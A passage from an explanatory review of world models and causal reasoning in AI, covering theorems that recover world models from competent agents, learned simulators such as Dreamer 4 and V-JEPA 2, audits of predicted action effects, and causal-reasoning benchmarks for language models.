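The workshop version of the algorithm needs other causal knowledge as input, namely which variables the action directly affects and how they respond. In another example from the paper, an agent controls a sprinkler and earns a reward for keeping the grass wet without wasting water. Given how the sprinkler and the rain affect the grass, the algorithm could use the agent's choices to work out how the month affects the chance of rain. The agent may well have learned what the sprinkler does, but this algorithm doesn't recover the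 sprinkler's effects from the agent's choices.

### Goals instead of changed environments

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) showed how to recover the effects of an agent's actions. The agent pursues many goals in a fixed environment with a finite number of states. It can always see the current state and can get from any state to any other.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its *depth* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is a relative form of regret. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time.

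The proof uses either-or goals that work like bets. Suppose each push on a stiff door has the same unknown chance $P$ of opening it. A robot has to push the door 25 times, closing it again whenever it opens. The robot succeeds if it begins by turning left and the door opens at most $k$ times, or if it begins by turning right and the door opens more than $k$ times.

Suppose $P$ is 0.3. For $k = 6$, the robot should turn right, because the door will open more than six times with probability 0.66. For $k = 7$, it should turn left, because the door will open at most seven times with probability 0.51. If we ask about each value of $k$, an optimal robot switches from right to left at 7, which gives an estimate for $P$ of 7/25, or 0.28. Doing the same for every combination of state, action and next state produces a complete world model.

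Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated probability $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Each attempt adds two subgoals and the opening bet adds one, so a goal with 25 attempts has depth 51. The table shows the largest possible error when $\delta$ is 0.1.

| Attempts | Depth | Largest error if P = 0.5 | Largest error if P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
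| 25 | 51 | 0.105 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.053 | 0.010 |
| 2,500 | 5,001 | 0.011 | 0.002 |

Even a poor agent must have an accurate model if it meets this standard for long enough goals. When $\delta$ is 0.9, the agent needs only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, and 225 attempts give the same bound as 25 attempts when $\delta$ is 0.1.

The probabilities of rare consequences are much less certain. With 25 attempts and a true probability of 1%, the possible error is twice the probability. An event this rare has a 78% chance of never happening in 25 attempts, so the best bet is always "at most $k$ times", even when $k$ is 0. A robot that assigned the event any probability below about 2.7%, including zero, would make the same bets.

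The theorem also does not cover irreversible accidents, because it assumes that the agent can always get back to any state. It therefore does not show that a competent agent has learned which rare mistakes would be permanent.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random actions. At depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least-trained agents to 0.034 for the most-trained. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee did not apply. However, the researchers had built the agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that a model can be extracted from an agent's choices, but not that an agent trained without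 a model will learn one.

The recovered model also leaves some causal questions open. In the earlier car example, an agent may know how each of its actions changes the battery charge and the brightness of the dashboard lights, and so achieve all its goals, without knowing which of the two affects the other. If someone replaced the bulbs, the agent would need to know this. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

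### Why short-sighted agents are an exception

An agent whose goal concerns only the next step does not need a world model. If its goal is to make a bell ring immediately and it has two buttons, it only needs to know which button is more likely to ring the bell. Its best choice is the same whether the probabilities are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%.

Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent chooses optimally on all such one-step goals, its choices give no information about the size of any transition probability. This is because the same choices would also be optimal in an environment where every action had the same effects, whatever the probabilities of those effects. Longer goals can give some information about these probabilities because they can make the agent compare one count with another, as in the door example.

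A recommendation system that only chooses between immediate outcomes could learn which of two articles a reader is more likely to click without learning how likely either click is. Its success would then not be evidence that it had a world model in this sense.

### Average performance, random choices and hidden states

Real agents fail at some tasks, often choose partly at random, and seldom see everything that matters. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves similar results for such agents. He assumes low regret only on average across a set of goals, and allows the agent to choose its actions at random.

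His proof also treats goals as bets. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and an agent bets against it one time in ten. The agent wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, which is 7.5% less than the best possible 80%. More generally, let $w$ be the probability that the agent makes the worse bet, and let $m$ be the distance between the event's probability and one half. The relative regret is then

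$$\delta = w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

An agent with low regret must therefore rarely choose the worse bet when one side is clearly better. It can choose the worse bet more often when the event is close to a coin toss, because those mistakes add little regret.

The weaker assumptions give a weaker guarantee. In Richens and colleagues' theorem, the possible error shrinks to zero as goals get longer. Nayebi's bound on the average error is always above the average regret, because an agent can do well on average and still be completely wrong about a few transitions.

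When part of the state is hidden, the agent also needs memory. In the earlier example, the agent can see the machine's speed but not its temperature. The machine may run at the same speed after a long rest or after hours of heavy use. Suppose speeding it up would cause overheating with probability 0.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. An agent that remembered nothing would have to bet the same way in both cases, and its average regret would be 0.375 whatever it did. To keep its regret low, the agent must remember whatever distinguishes the two histories.

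Simple bets do not reveal exact probabilities in such environments, since an agent would bet on an event whether its chance was 60% or 90%. Nayebi therefore lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The point at which the agent switches to the lottery reveals the probability. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the typical error is guaranteed to be at most 0.15. Nayebi contrasts these results with other recent extensions, including one by Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), that focus on recovering an explicit model when the agent can see the full state.

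Nayebi has to assume that choosing an action amounts to intervening on it in order to treat the recovered model as causal. If the probability of an outcome given the action differs from its probability under intervention, the difference adds directly to the possible error. The assumption is reasonable when the agent chooses its actions using only what it can observe, for the reasons Schulte and Poupart gave.

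Nayebi also proves that even a perfect model of this kind is not generally enough to answer counterfactual questions unless the outcomes are certain. The effects of each action on its own do not determine how the outcomes of different actions would be related in the same case, such as whether the drug would have saved the untreated patient.

### From the theorems to real systems

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. An agent trained only to choose actions could still meet the theorem's conditions, but its policy would then contain the information in a world model. The theorem therefore does not imply that designers have to build in a separate one.

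Showing that a real system meets those conditions is much harder. Richens and Everitt require low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every variable in the environment. A variable that is either 0 or 1 allows four local interventions: leaving it alone, reversing it, setting it to 0, or setting it to 1. Ten such variables allow over a million combinations, even before mixing. A system that does well in a hundred changed environments has therefore been tested on very little of this range.

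Richens and Everitt expect an agent that adapts to fewer changes to still have a causal model, though a less complete one. Richens and colleagues note that their proof uses only a small share of the possible goals, about $n$ for each transition, where $n$ is the number of attempts at that transition. In practice, this is still a large number. Their test environment has 20 states and five actions, which gives 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so 25 attempts at each would take about 50,000 goals.

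One could also object that the either-or goals are almost direct questions about probabilities. An agent that correctly bets on how often a door will open must know roughly how likely it is to open, so the theorem may seem to assume what it proves. Richens and colleagues think assuming competence is easier to defend than assuming a world model, because researchers can measure competence. They also suspect that many other sets of tasks would support the same conclusion. But until someone identifies such sets among ordinary tasks, success at booking flights or writing software does not show that an agent meets the theorem's conditions.

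The theorems also don't show how an agent uses the information in its policy. An enormous table could list the best first move for every goal in the door example. We could work out the door's probability from that table, even though it makes no predictions and does no planning. Richens and colleagues accept this, and claim only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

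Finding out whether an agent uses such a model requires a different kind of evidence. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When the researchers changed the network's internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike any in its training data. This showed that the network used the representation, at least to predict moves.

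The theorems also do not imply that training will produce a competent agent. Richens and Everitt say that an incentive to learn a causal model is not enough if the training data cannot identify one. Their proof shows that the limits of passive data also limit how well an agent can adapt.

The two-variable example shows how large this limit can be. Suppose an agent has trained only on passive records and knows that someone will set $X$ to 1 with probability 0.8, and will otherwise set $Y$ to 0. If $X$ causes $Y$, then $Y = 1$ with probability 0.72 and the agent should guess 1. If $X$ has no effect on $Y$, the probability is 0.40 and it should guess 0. Guessing 0 has a regret of 0.44 in the first case, and guessing 1 has a regret of 0.20 in the second. Even if the agent randomizes its guess with the best possible odds, it can't guarantee a regret below about 0.14 in both cases.

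A few trials of setting $X$ could lower that figure, and so could a prior that happened to favour the right mechanism, but more passive records would not.

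## Learned simulators tested on untried actions

When a world model is a separate component, researchers can test its predictions directly instead of inferring them from an agent's choices. They can give it an action that nobody took in its training data and compare its prediction with the real outcome. Such models usually learn from video, games or robot recordings, and their designers supply no causal graph.

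### Practising inside a learned simulator

In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed that an agent could train entirely inside a simulation that a neural network had learned to generate. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) credit them with reviving the idea of world models. The Dreamer systems later applied this approach to harder tasks. The version in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human recordings, but its agents had up to 100 million steps of real play to do it.

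Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, removed the real game from training. Their system, Dreamer 4, learns only from 2,541 hours of recorded human play:

1. One network compresses each video frame into a *latent state*, a set of numbers from which a decoder can redraw the picture.
2. A second network receives the latent states so far and the player's mouse and keyboard actions, and predicts the next latent state. During training, the program mixes the true next state with random noise, and the network has to restore it. When the network later generates its own frames, it starts from pure noise and refines it in four passes.
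3. The system learns to predict what a player attempting a given task would do next, and whether the task has succeeded. This provides a starting policy and a source of reward.
4. Starting from a recorded frame, the policy picks an action, the world model predicts the next state, and the cycle repeats. Reinforcement learning favours actions that turn out better than expected in these imagined games, while a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point.

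In symbols, the last step alternates between

$$a_t \sim \pi(a \mid z_{\le t}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad z_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(z \mid z_{\le t}, a_{\le t})$$

where $z$ is a latent state, $a$ an action, $\pi$ the policy and $p_\theta$ the world model. Only $\pi$ changes at this stage. A policy that exploits a mistake in $p_\theta$ will therefore look successful until it reaches the real game.

Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to find a diamond. Another agent started from Gemma 3, a model pretrained on images and text, and learned to imitate the same recordings. It made an iron pickaxe in only 11% of games.

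Dreamer 4 also improved on its starting policy by practicing in imagined games, so its predictions must have been accurate enough to show which departures from recorded play would help. This tests the predictions in new situations, since every world was new, although the game's rules stayed the same. It tests new actions less strongly, because the penalty discouraged anything very unlike what players did.

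### Separating an action's effect from a player's plans

Recordings of human play can mislead a world model in the same way as hospital records, because players choose their actions for reasons. Dreamer 4's design guards against two such errors. First, the part of the network that predicts frames does not receive the agent's task as input. If it did, it might learn that diamonds tend to appear when someone is looking for them. Second, Hafner and colleagues train the frame predictor on a uniform sample of the recordings, without the extra clips they chose because a task succeeded. A jump over lava might work half the time in general but every time in those clips, so training on them would make the predictor overestimate the jump's chance of success.

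A player's memory is harder to deal with, because Dreamer 4's input covers only the last 9.6 seconds of play. If a player turns round to go back to a chest she passed a minute ago, she is acting on information the model lacks, so the model may learn that turning round tends to reveal chests. These recordings may be confounded under Schulte and Poupart's test, because nobody could reproduce her play from the last 9.6 seconds alone.

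To see how models respond to someone else's choices, a person attempted 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, in each of several Minecraft simulators. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4, 5 in the larger version of Oasis, and none in Lucid. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis filled in large structures that the player had never built. People who place a few blocks usually place more, so Oasis may have been predicting typical play instead of the effect of the player's key presses. In Dreamer 4, items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

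A model may need few recorded actions if it has plenty of video. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of Dreamer 4 on all the video but gave them the actions for only part of it. They measured how closely the predicted frames matched real ones, on a scale where a model trained without actions scores 0% and one trained with all of them scores 100%. A version given 100 hours of actions scored 85% on one measure of similarity and 100% on another.

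In a further test, the training data included actions only for the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape of forests and oceans. For two other regions, which look very different, it included video without actions. The model scored 76% and 80% in those regions, which shows that a model can predict the effects of familiar actions in new situations. However, walking and turning work the same way in all three regions, and the test used actions that players had taken in the two other regions.

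### How errors build up

A planner predicts further ahead by feeding a world model's predictions back into the model, so errors accumulate. If each step is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the probability that all steps in a 100-step forecast are right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

A more general bound does not require independence. Suppose that at every step of a plan, whatever has happened so far, the model's probability for any event at the next step is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. Its probability for anything that could happen over $H$ steps is then off by at most

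$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^H \le H\varepsilon$$

If each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, the forecast of the total reward over $H$ steps is off by at most $\varepsilon H(H+1)/2$. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, this bound is 0.55 for 10 steps and 2.1 for 20, so doubling the length of a plan roughly quadruples the possible error.

The bound requires accuracy on the actions in the plan, and a low average error on recorded data does not guarantee that. If an action makes up 1% of the records, a model could be wrong about it every time and still have an average error of 1%. A plan that relied on that action would go wrong as soon as the agent took it.

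In continuous systems, a lot depends on whether the system itself magnifies small differences. If each step adds an error of at most $e$ and multiplies existing errors by at most $L$, the error after $H$ steps is at most

$$e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1})$$

An error of 1 millimetre per step can grow to 5 centimetres after 50 steps if $L$ is 1, and to 1.2 metres if $L$ is 1.1. If $L$ is 0.9, the error never exceeds 1 centimetre. A robot sliding a heavy box is therefore much easier to simulate than one balancing a pole.

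Designers can limit the damage from prediction errors in several ways. Dreamer 4 adds a little noise to its own past frames so that later predictions do not depend on their exact details. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that keep imagined sequences short enough to stay accurate, and others that compare several models' predictions and replan when they disagree. Disagreement does not reveal every error, because models that learned from the same confounded records can all make the same mistake.

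### Predicting pictures or representations

Dreamer 4 can draw each frame it predicts, but the computer scientist Yann LeCun argues for a different kind of model. In 2022 he proposed an architecture for autonomous machines built around a world model, which would fill in missing information about the present and predict the results of imagined actions. Zidan and colleagues connect this proposal to the criticism that language models lack a grounded understanding of the continuous physical world because they work with text.

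LeCun also co-authored *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for learning about the world mostly by watching it. He and his colleagues argue that video generators waste effort on details that nobody could predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. A *joint-embedding predictor* like V-JEPA 2 hides part of a video and predicts only an encoder's representation of the hidden part, which can leave such details out. This task would be trivial if the encoder gave every video the same representation. To prevent that, the training targets come from a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

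This first stage used more than a million hours of video and no actions. Assran and colleagues note that its predictions do not directly take the effects of an agent's actions into account. They therefore froze the encoder and trained a second network to predict the next representation from the current one and a robot arm's movement, using under 62 hours of recordings of people operating an arm. To reach a goal shown in a photograph, the system looks for the movements that solve

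$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T} \big\lVert P(a_1,\dots,a_T;\, s, z) - z_{\text{goal}} \big\rVert_1$$

Here $s$ is the arm's position, $z$ and $z_{\text{goal}}$ represent the current camera image and the photograph, and $P$ is the predicted representation after $T$ movements. The robot carries out only the first movement, then takes a new image and plans again, so prediction errors have little time to build up.

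The system worked on real robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. In three reaching tests, the gripper came within 4 centimetres of its target. The system could also pick up objects and put them down elsewhere. In one reaching task, Assran and colleagues compared the predicted results of many different movements. The predicted distance to the goal was smallest near the movement that would have reached it, so the network had learned something about what each movement does.

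The rooms and objects were unfamiliar, but the movements were familiar. The researchers limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger movements were rare in the training data. The data also recorded the arm's actual movements as "actions", rather than the operator's commands. If an operator had tried to push the gripper into a table and it had not moved, the data would show no action. The network therefore had little opportunity to learn which commands fail.

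A robot can also learn its world model from its own experience. Chu and colleagues cite DayDreamer, a 2023 project that ran Dreamer on physical robots and trained it on sensor data the robots collected as they acted. Training on physical robots avoids the differences between a simulator and the real world, but the robots collect data slowly.

Parts of LeCun's case are open to dispute. Dreamer 4's latent states have to keep enough detail to redraw each frame, yet an agent learned useful behaviour inside the model, so generating pictures does not rule out planning. An encoder that discards details may discard one that matters, such as whether a finger is touching a cup. The theorems about competent agents also imply that a system could contain a world model without a separate component for one.

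Learning mainly by watching also risks confounding. People in cooking videos touch pans with bare hands mostly when the pans are cool, so a model that cannot see heat could learn that pans are safe to touch. In *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI*, Gupta, Gong and colleagues (2024) say that how best to use such data is an open question, and argue that answering it requires causal considerations. They also hold that predictive models can be causal. They want researchers to rely more on experiments, since an agent with a body or a simulator can act and check whether a prediction was right.

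### Checking the response to a changed action

Chu and colleagues report that benchmarks for world models usually measure the quality of a model's output or whether an agent completes a task, and seldom check whether predictions change appropriately when the action changes. They cite WorldSimBench and WorldModelBench as evidence that a video can look realistic while showing the wrong response to an action.

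Chu and colleagues propose to run a model twice from the same starting point, with two plans that differ only at step $k$, and measure how far apart the predictions end up. They call this *counterfactual outcome deviation*:

$$\text{COD}(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[d(\hat z_H^{(1)}, \hat z_H^{(2)})\big]$$

Here $\hat z_H^{(1)}$ and $\hat z_H^{(2)}$ are the two predicted final states, and $d$ is a distance that suits the task. A score near zero means that the action has little effect on the model's predictions. A high score is harder to interpret, because the measure does not compare the predictions with real outcomes. If pushing harder moves a block 2 centimetres further, a model that predicts 6 centimetres gets a higher score than one that predicts 2. The paper's other main measure, *action success rate*, is the share of tasks that an agent completes in the real environment when it plans with the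 model. This measure does depend on real outcomes, but a low rate could be due to the planner rather than the model.

Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, compare the predicted response with the true one. They run a simulator twice from the same state, changing only the first action, and record the difference $\Delta$ between the results. They do the same with the world model to get $\hat\Delta$, and compute

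$$AP = \frac{\lVert \hat\Delta - \Delta \rVert}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

In the block example, a model that predicts the harder push will move the block an extra 2 centimetres scores 0, one that predicts no extra movement scores 1, and one that predicts an extra 6 centimetres scores 2. A model that always places the block 5 centimetres too far left can still score 0, because the error is the same in both runs and cancels out. The reported figure averages over 34,400 changed actions and gives more weight to those with larger effects.

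Gaggar and colleagues applied this audit to TD-MPC2, an existing world model for robot control, on two simulated tasks, pushing a cube to a target and inserting a peg into a box. They retrained only the part that predicts the next state, using 100,000 interactions of one of three kinds. The table shows results five steps after the change.

| Training data | Push: error in predicted state | Push: AP | Peg: error in predicted state | Peg: AP |
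|---|---|---|---|---|
| A skilled policy's actions | 0.039 | 0.72 | 0.154 | 1.39 |
| The same, with random noise added to the actions | 0.033 | 0.62 | 0.120 | 0.75 |
| An even sweep of the workspace | 0.135 | 2.28 | 0.218 | 1.53 |

On the peg task, the model trained on skilled actions responded so badly to the change that no response would have been better. Accuracy on the original plan does not reveal this problem. When predicting one step ahead, the models with and without noise had the same error in the predicted state, 0.025, but their AP scores were 0.65 and 0.89, respectively.

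A likely reason is that a skilled policy nearly always does the same thing in the same situation, so its records contain little evidence about what other actions would have done. Random noise makes each action partly independent of the situation, much as random assignment does for treatments in a medical trial. The sweep of the workspace also included many kinds of movement, but few in the situations that matter for the task. To be useful, interventions have to be varied and occur in those situations.

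Training with noise did not help on the push task, where the model trained with it did worse than the one trained without it at both one step and ten. Ten steps after the change, no model did clearly better on either task than a prediction that ignored the change, and the worst score was 3.65. Errors in predicting an action's effect can therefore build up just as errors in predicting the state do.

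This audit tests untried actions in familiar situations, with the mechanism unchanged. It covers only one base model. Part of each score comes from how positions are read out of the latent state, so even perfect predictions would give an AP of 0.37 for pushing and 0.19 for the peg. The audit also needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same state, so it does not yet work on real robots. Gaggar and colleagues do not establish how closely a better AP score translates into better planning.

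### The law or a shortcut

Accurate predictions might come from a general law or from a pattern that happens to hold in the training data. In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulated clips of simple moving objects. The generators predicted motion well in conditions like those in training but failed in others. Chu and colleagues say the generators mimicked training examples instead of learning general physical principles, even at larger scale. Kang's study tested new situations but involved no actions.

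Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used planets to look for the same weakness. They simulated orbits using Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict the planets' positions. It did so accurately, even for solar systems absent from its training. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet. By Newton's law of gravitation, this depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

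$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The network predicted forces poorly. When the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions, the program returned a nonsensical law, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

A network can predict orbits well without using Newton's law of gravitation. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus decades before Newton explained them. If the sun's position is known, three points are enough to fix the ellipse, so a network given a long stretch of an orbit can continue it by geometry, without needing the masses or forces.

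The experiment tests whether the network can use what it has learned for a new purpose, not whether it can predict the effects of an intervention. Pushing a planet would usually put it on another ellipse, and the network might predict the new path well after seeing a few positions. The failure on forces is evidence that the network lacks a general law, but it does not show how well the network would predict a pushed planet's path.

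Vafa and colleagues found similar shortcuts in networks trained on Othello. They gave each board position a random label, showed a network a few examples, and checked which other positions it treated alike. The networks tended to group positions that allowed the same next moves, even when the boards differed. This is compatible with Kenneth Li and colleagues' earlier result, since a network may use its representation of the board to predict moves and still rely on something simpler when it learns a new task.

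More data alone did not fix the problem with orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that a transformer the size of GPT-2 did not form an internal representation of gravitational forces, even when trained on as many as 20 billion tokens, the units into which such a network divides its data. The paper looks for the cause in the network's inductive biases. One of these is how much of the past the network can use. A network limited to the last few positions would be less able to fit an ellipse and more likely to learn how the sun's pull changes a planet's velocity.

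Changing the mechanism itself would better distinguish the two kinds of knowledge. If the sun's mass suddenly doubled, Newton's law implies that a planet on a circular orbit would fall to a third of its original distance before swinging back out. A network that had only learned to continue ellipses would predict that the planet would stay on its circle.

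## Language models answering causal questions

A video model has to work out how the world responds to actions from recordings alone, but a language model also learns from what people have written about causes. Its training text includes reports of experiments, repair manuals, recipes, accident investigations and people's opinions about what makes them ill. Training on this text is passive, but many of the writers had intervened and recorded what happened. In the two-variable example, a billion passive records could not show whether $X$ causes $Y$, but one sentence reporting the results of twenty experiments could almost settle the question, if the learner trusted it.

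Language models can learn false causal claims from text, because they are trained to predict what people write, and people state false causal claims as confidently as true ones. People also rarely write that two events are unrelated. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, suggest that this imbalance may explain why GPT models tend to report causal links between events that have none. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) tested whether 21 models could tell if one statement explains another, and found that they relied on how similar the statements were in meaning.

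Much of what people write reports interventions, as a drug trial does, or makes counterfactual claims, as a fire investigator does in writing that a closed door would have saved the building. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) overlooks such text when it argues that language models struggle with hypothetical questions because their training data are purely observational and factual. It is less clear whether a model can apply what it reads about interventions and counterfactuals to a case that none of the text describes.

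### Recall, calculation and inference

Tests of causal reasoning in language models measure at least three different abilities:

- *Recall* of a known causal fact. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) includes examples such as whether ultraviolet radiation causes skin cancer.
- *Calculation* of an effect from a stated graph and numbers, such as whether the hospital's drug helps, given the arrows and the recovery rates.
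- *Inference* of causes from new data, such as which of three unfamiliar variables affects which, given how they vary together.

Early results mostly concerned recall of known causal relationships. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT-4 picked the right causal direction for about 97% of the Tübingen cause–effect pairs. SLOPPY and HECI, which use only the variables' numerical values, get at most 70%. But GPT-4 was given only the variables' names, and anyone who knows what altitude and temperature are can tell from the names that altitude affects temperature.

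In the same year, Matej Zečević and colleagues called language models "causal parrots". *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) summarizes their objection as the claim that models recite correlations among the causal facts in their training text instead of making inferences. This would explain GPT-4's success on the Tübingen pairs.

The objection that language models recall causal facts rather than derive them matters less for planning than it may seem. An agent that correctly recalls that mixing bleach and ammonia produces a toxic gas does not need to derive it. Recall fails when nobody has written about the system, or when a familiar fact does not hold in the case at hand.

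### CLadder and Corr2Cause

Zhijing Jin and colleagues built the CLadder benchmark in 2023 to test calculation separately from recall. A program picks a causal graph with probabilities, computes the answer to a question about it, and puts the question into words. Its roughly 10,000 problems cover all three of Pearl's levels. According to *CRAwDAD* (2025), some problems deliberately contradict real-world knowledge and others use randomly generated variables.

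A question in this style about the hospital might read: "Severity affects treatment and recovery, and treatment affects recovery. Mild patients recover 80% of the time untreated and 90% treated. Severe patients recover 40% of the time untreated and 50% treated. Half of all patients are severe. Does treatment increase the chance of recovery?" To answer it, a model has to:

1. recognise that the question is about an intervention, so severity no longer influences who gets treated
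2. average over severity with the adjustment formula, which gives a 70% chance of recovery with treatment and 60% without it
3. compare the two and answer yes.

All the answers are yes or no, so guessing gets half of them right. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) gives the original scores as 52.2% for GPT-3.5 and 62.0% for GPT-4.

Corr2Cause, a second benchmark by Jin and colleagues, tests whether models can infer causation from correlation. In a simple item, a model might be told that $A$ and $B$ are correlated, $B$ and $C$ are correlated, and $A$ and $C$ are independent, then asked whether $A$ directly causes $B$. If there are no hidden causes, the only graph that fits is a collider, in which $A$ and $C$ both cause $B$, as charge and fuel both affect whether the car starts. The claim is therefore valid. If $A$ and $C$ were instead correlated, but independent once $B$ is known, two chains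 and a fork would fit, and the claim would be invalid because it has to be true in all three.

Only about 15% of the claims are valid, so researchers report an F1 score, here out of 100, instead of accuracy. GPT-4 scored 29, and random guessing scored 20. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) reports that a smaller model trained on the benchmark scored 95, but only 55 when the test questions were paraphrased. Renaming the variables cut a trained GPT-3's score from 86 to 47. These models had evidently learned much more about the wording than about causal inference.

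Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar then tested two *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. With a single prompt that laid out the steps of the PC algorithm, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 65. When each step had its own prompt, the scores rose to 84 and 80. So these models can carry out a known discovery method fairly well once someone tells them which one to use. Their task was also easier than PC's, because PC has to find the independences in raw data.

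Roy and Parbhoo claim to prove that neither further training nor examples in the prompt can overcome failures on this kind of task. Their motivating example is a chain and a fork that have the same correlations but, they say, need opposite answers. However, Corr2Cause gives both the same answer because they are observationally equivalent.

### Shortcuts in the questions

CLadder scores have since risen to about 94%, but a model may score highly without doing the calculation. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions. They also tested models on CounterBench, an independent set of counterfactual questions about abstract variables. Guessing gets 50% on both.

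| | CLadder | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.6% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.5, without reasoning | 81.4% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5% | 52.1% |
| Random forest trained on CLadder | 86.8% | 79.1% |

The random forest, a simple statistical classifier, received only surface features rather than the full text of the questions. These features included a question's length, whether certain words appeared, and the first, second and last probabilities.

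It did well because CLadder's questions contain shortcuts. Comparing the first two probabilities is almost always enough to answer the questions about average treatment effects. In the hospital question these are 80% and 90%, and comparing them gives the right answer without the graph or the other numbers. The shortcut would fail if treated severe patients recovered only 20% of the time. Treating everyone would then lead to 55% recovery and treating no one to 60%, but the first two numbers would still be 80% and 90%.

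Clarke and colleagues think the leading models probably learned such patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. When the researchers deleted the background and the causal graph from the questions, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted one or all of the probabilities, the models still answered 61% to 71% of the questions correctly.

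The deletions are weaker evidence than they look because the questions used ordinary words. Someone who knows how hospitals work could answer the question above without the graph, since illness comes before treatment. A model could also guess better than chance about familiar causes without any numbers. Deleting the graph from questions with invented words would be a better test, because neither people nor models could fill in the graph's arrows from memory.

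The results of another experiment are harder to explain by background knowledge. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but got it wrong almost every time after the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question about other variables, it was right only 8% of the time with the original wording.

The CounterBench scores are hard to interpret. The random forest scored 79% on CounterBench, so the benchmark must contain surface patterns too. Yet models that scored so high on CLadder did no better than guessing on CounterBench, which is odd. The prompt asked for one-word answers, which may have hurt the models that could not reason first, but GPT-5.5 did no better with reasoning.

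However, recalling causal facts cannot explain the CLadder scores. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.1% on questions with nonsense words and 95.2% on questions that contradict common sense, about the same as on ordinary questions. It either did the calculations or used patterns in how the questions are written, and CLadder cannot show which.

### Questions about a passage

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, tested whether models can use causal information from a text. They collected 4,145 passages and wrote three multiple-choice questions about each, with help from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one example, a patient has a blocked artery that went untreated for four hours while the damage to his heart muscle grew. The questions concern:

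- *causal discovery*: what cut off the blood supply to the heart?
- *intervention*: what would happen if doctors performed a procedure that reopens arteries?
- *counterfactuals*: would there have been less damage if doctors had found the blockage at the first screening?

To prevent models from answering from memory, the researchers kept only pairs of events that three language models, including GPT-5, classified as unrelated without the passage. The table gives accuracy for prompts without worked examples. Each question had five options, so random guessing would get 20%.

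| | Causal discovery | Intervention | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |

Every model did worst on counterfactuals, and even the best model's gap with people grew from about 2 points to 18. Worked examples raised Gemini 3 Pro's counterfactual score to 77.5%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored highest overall, but their developers have since released stronger models, so these scores do not measure what current models can do.

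The mistakes suggest that models often depart from the passage. About half of Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers to counterfactual questions were statements the passage did not support. On causal discovery, its most common mistake was choosing a true but irrelevant detail. Repeating the relevant sentences in the prompt raised accuracy by 2.5 to 4.6 points.

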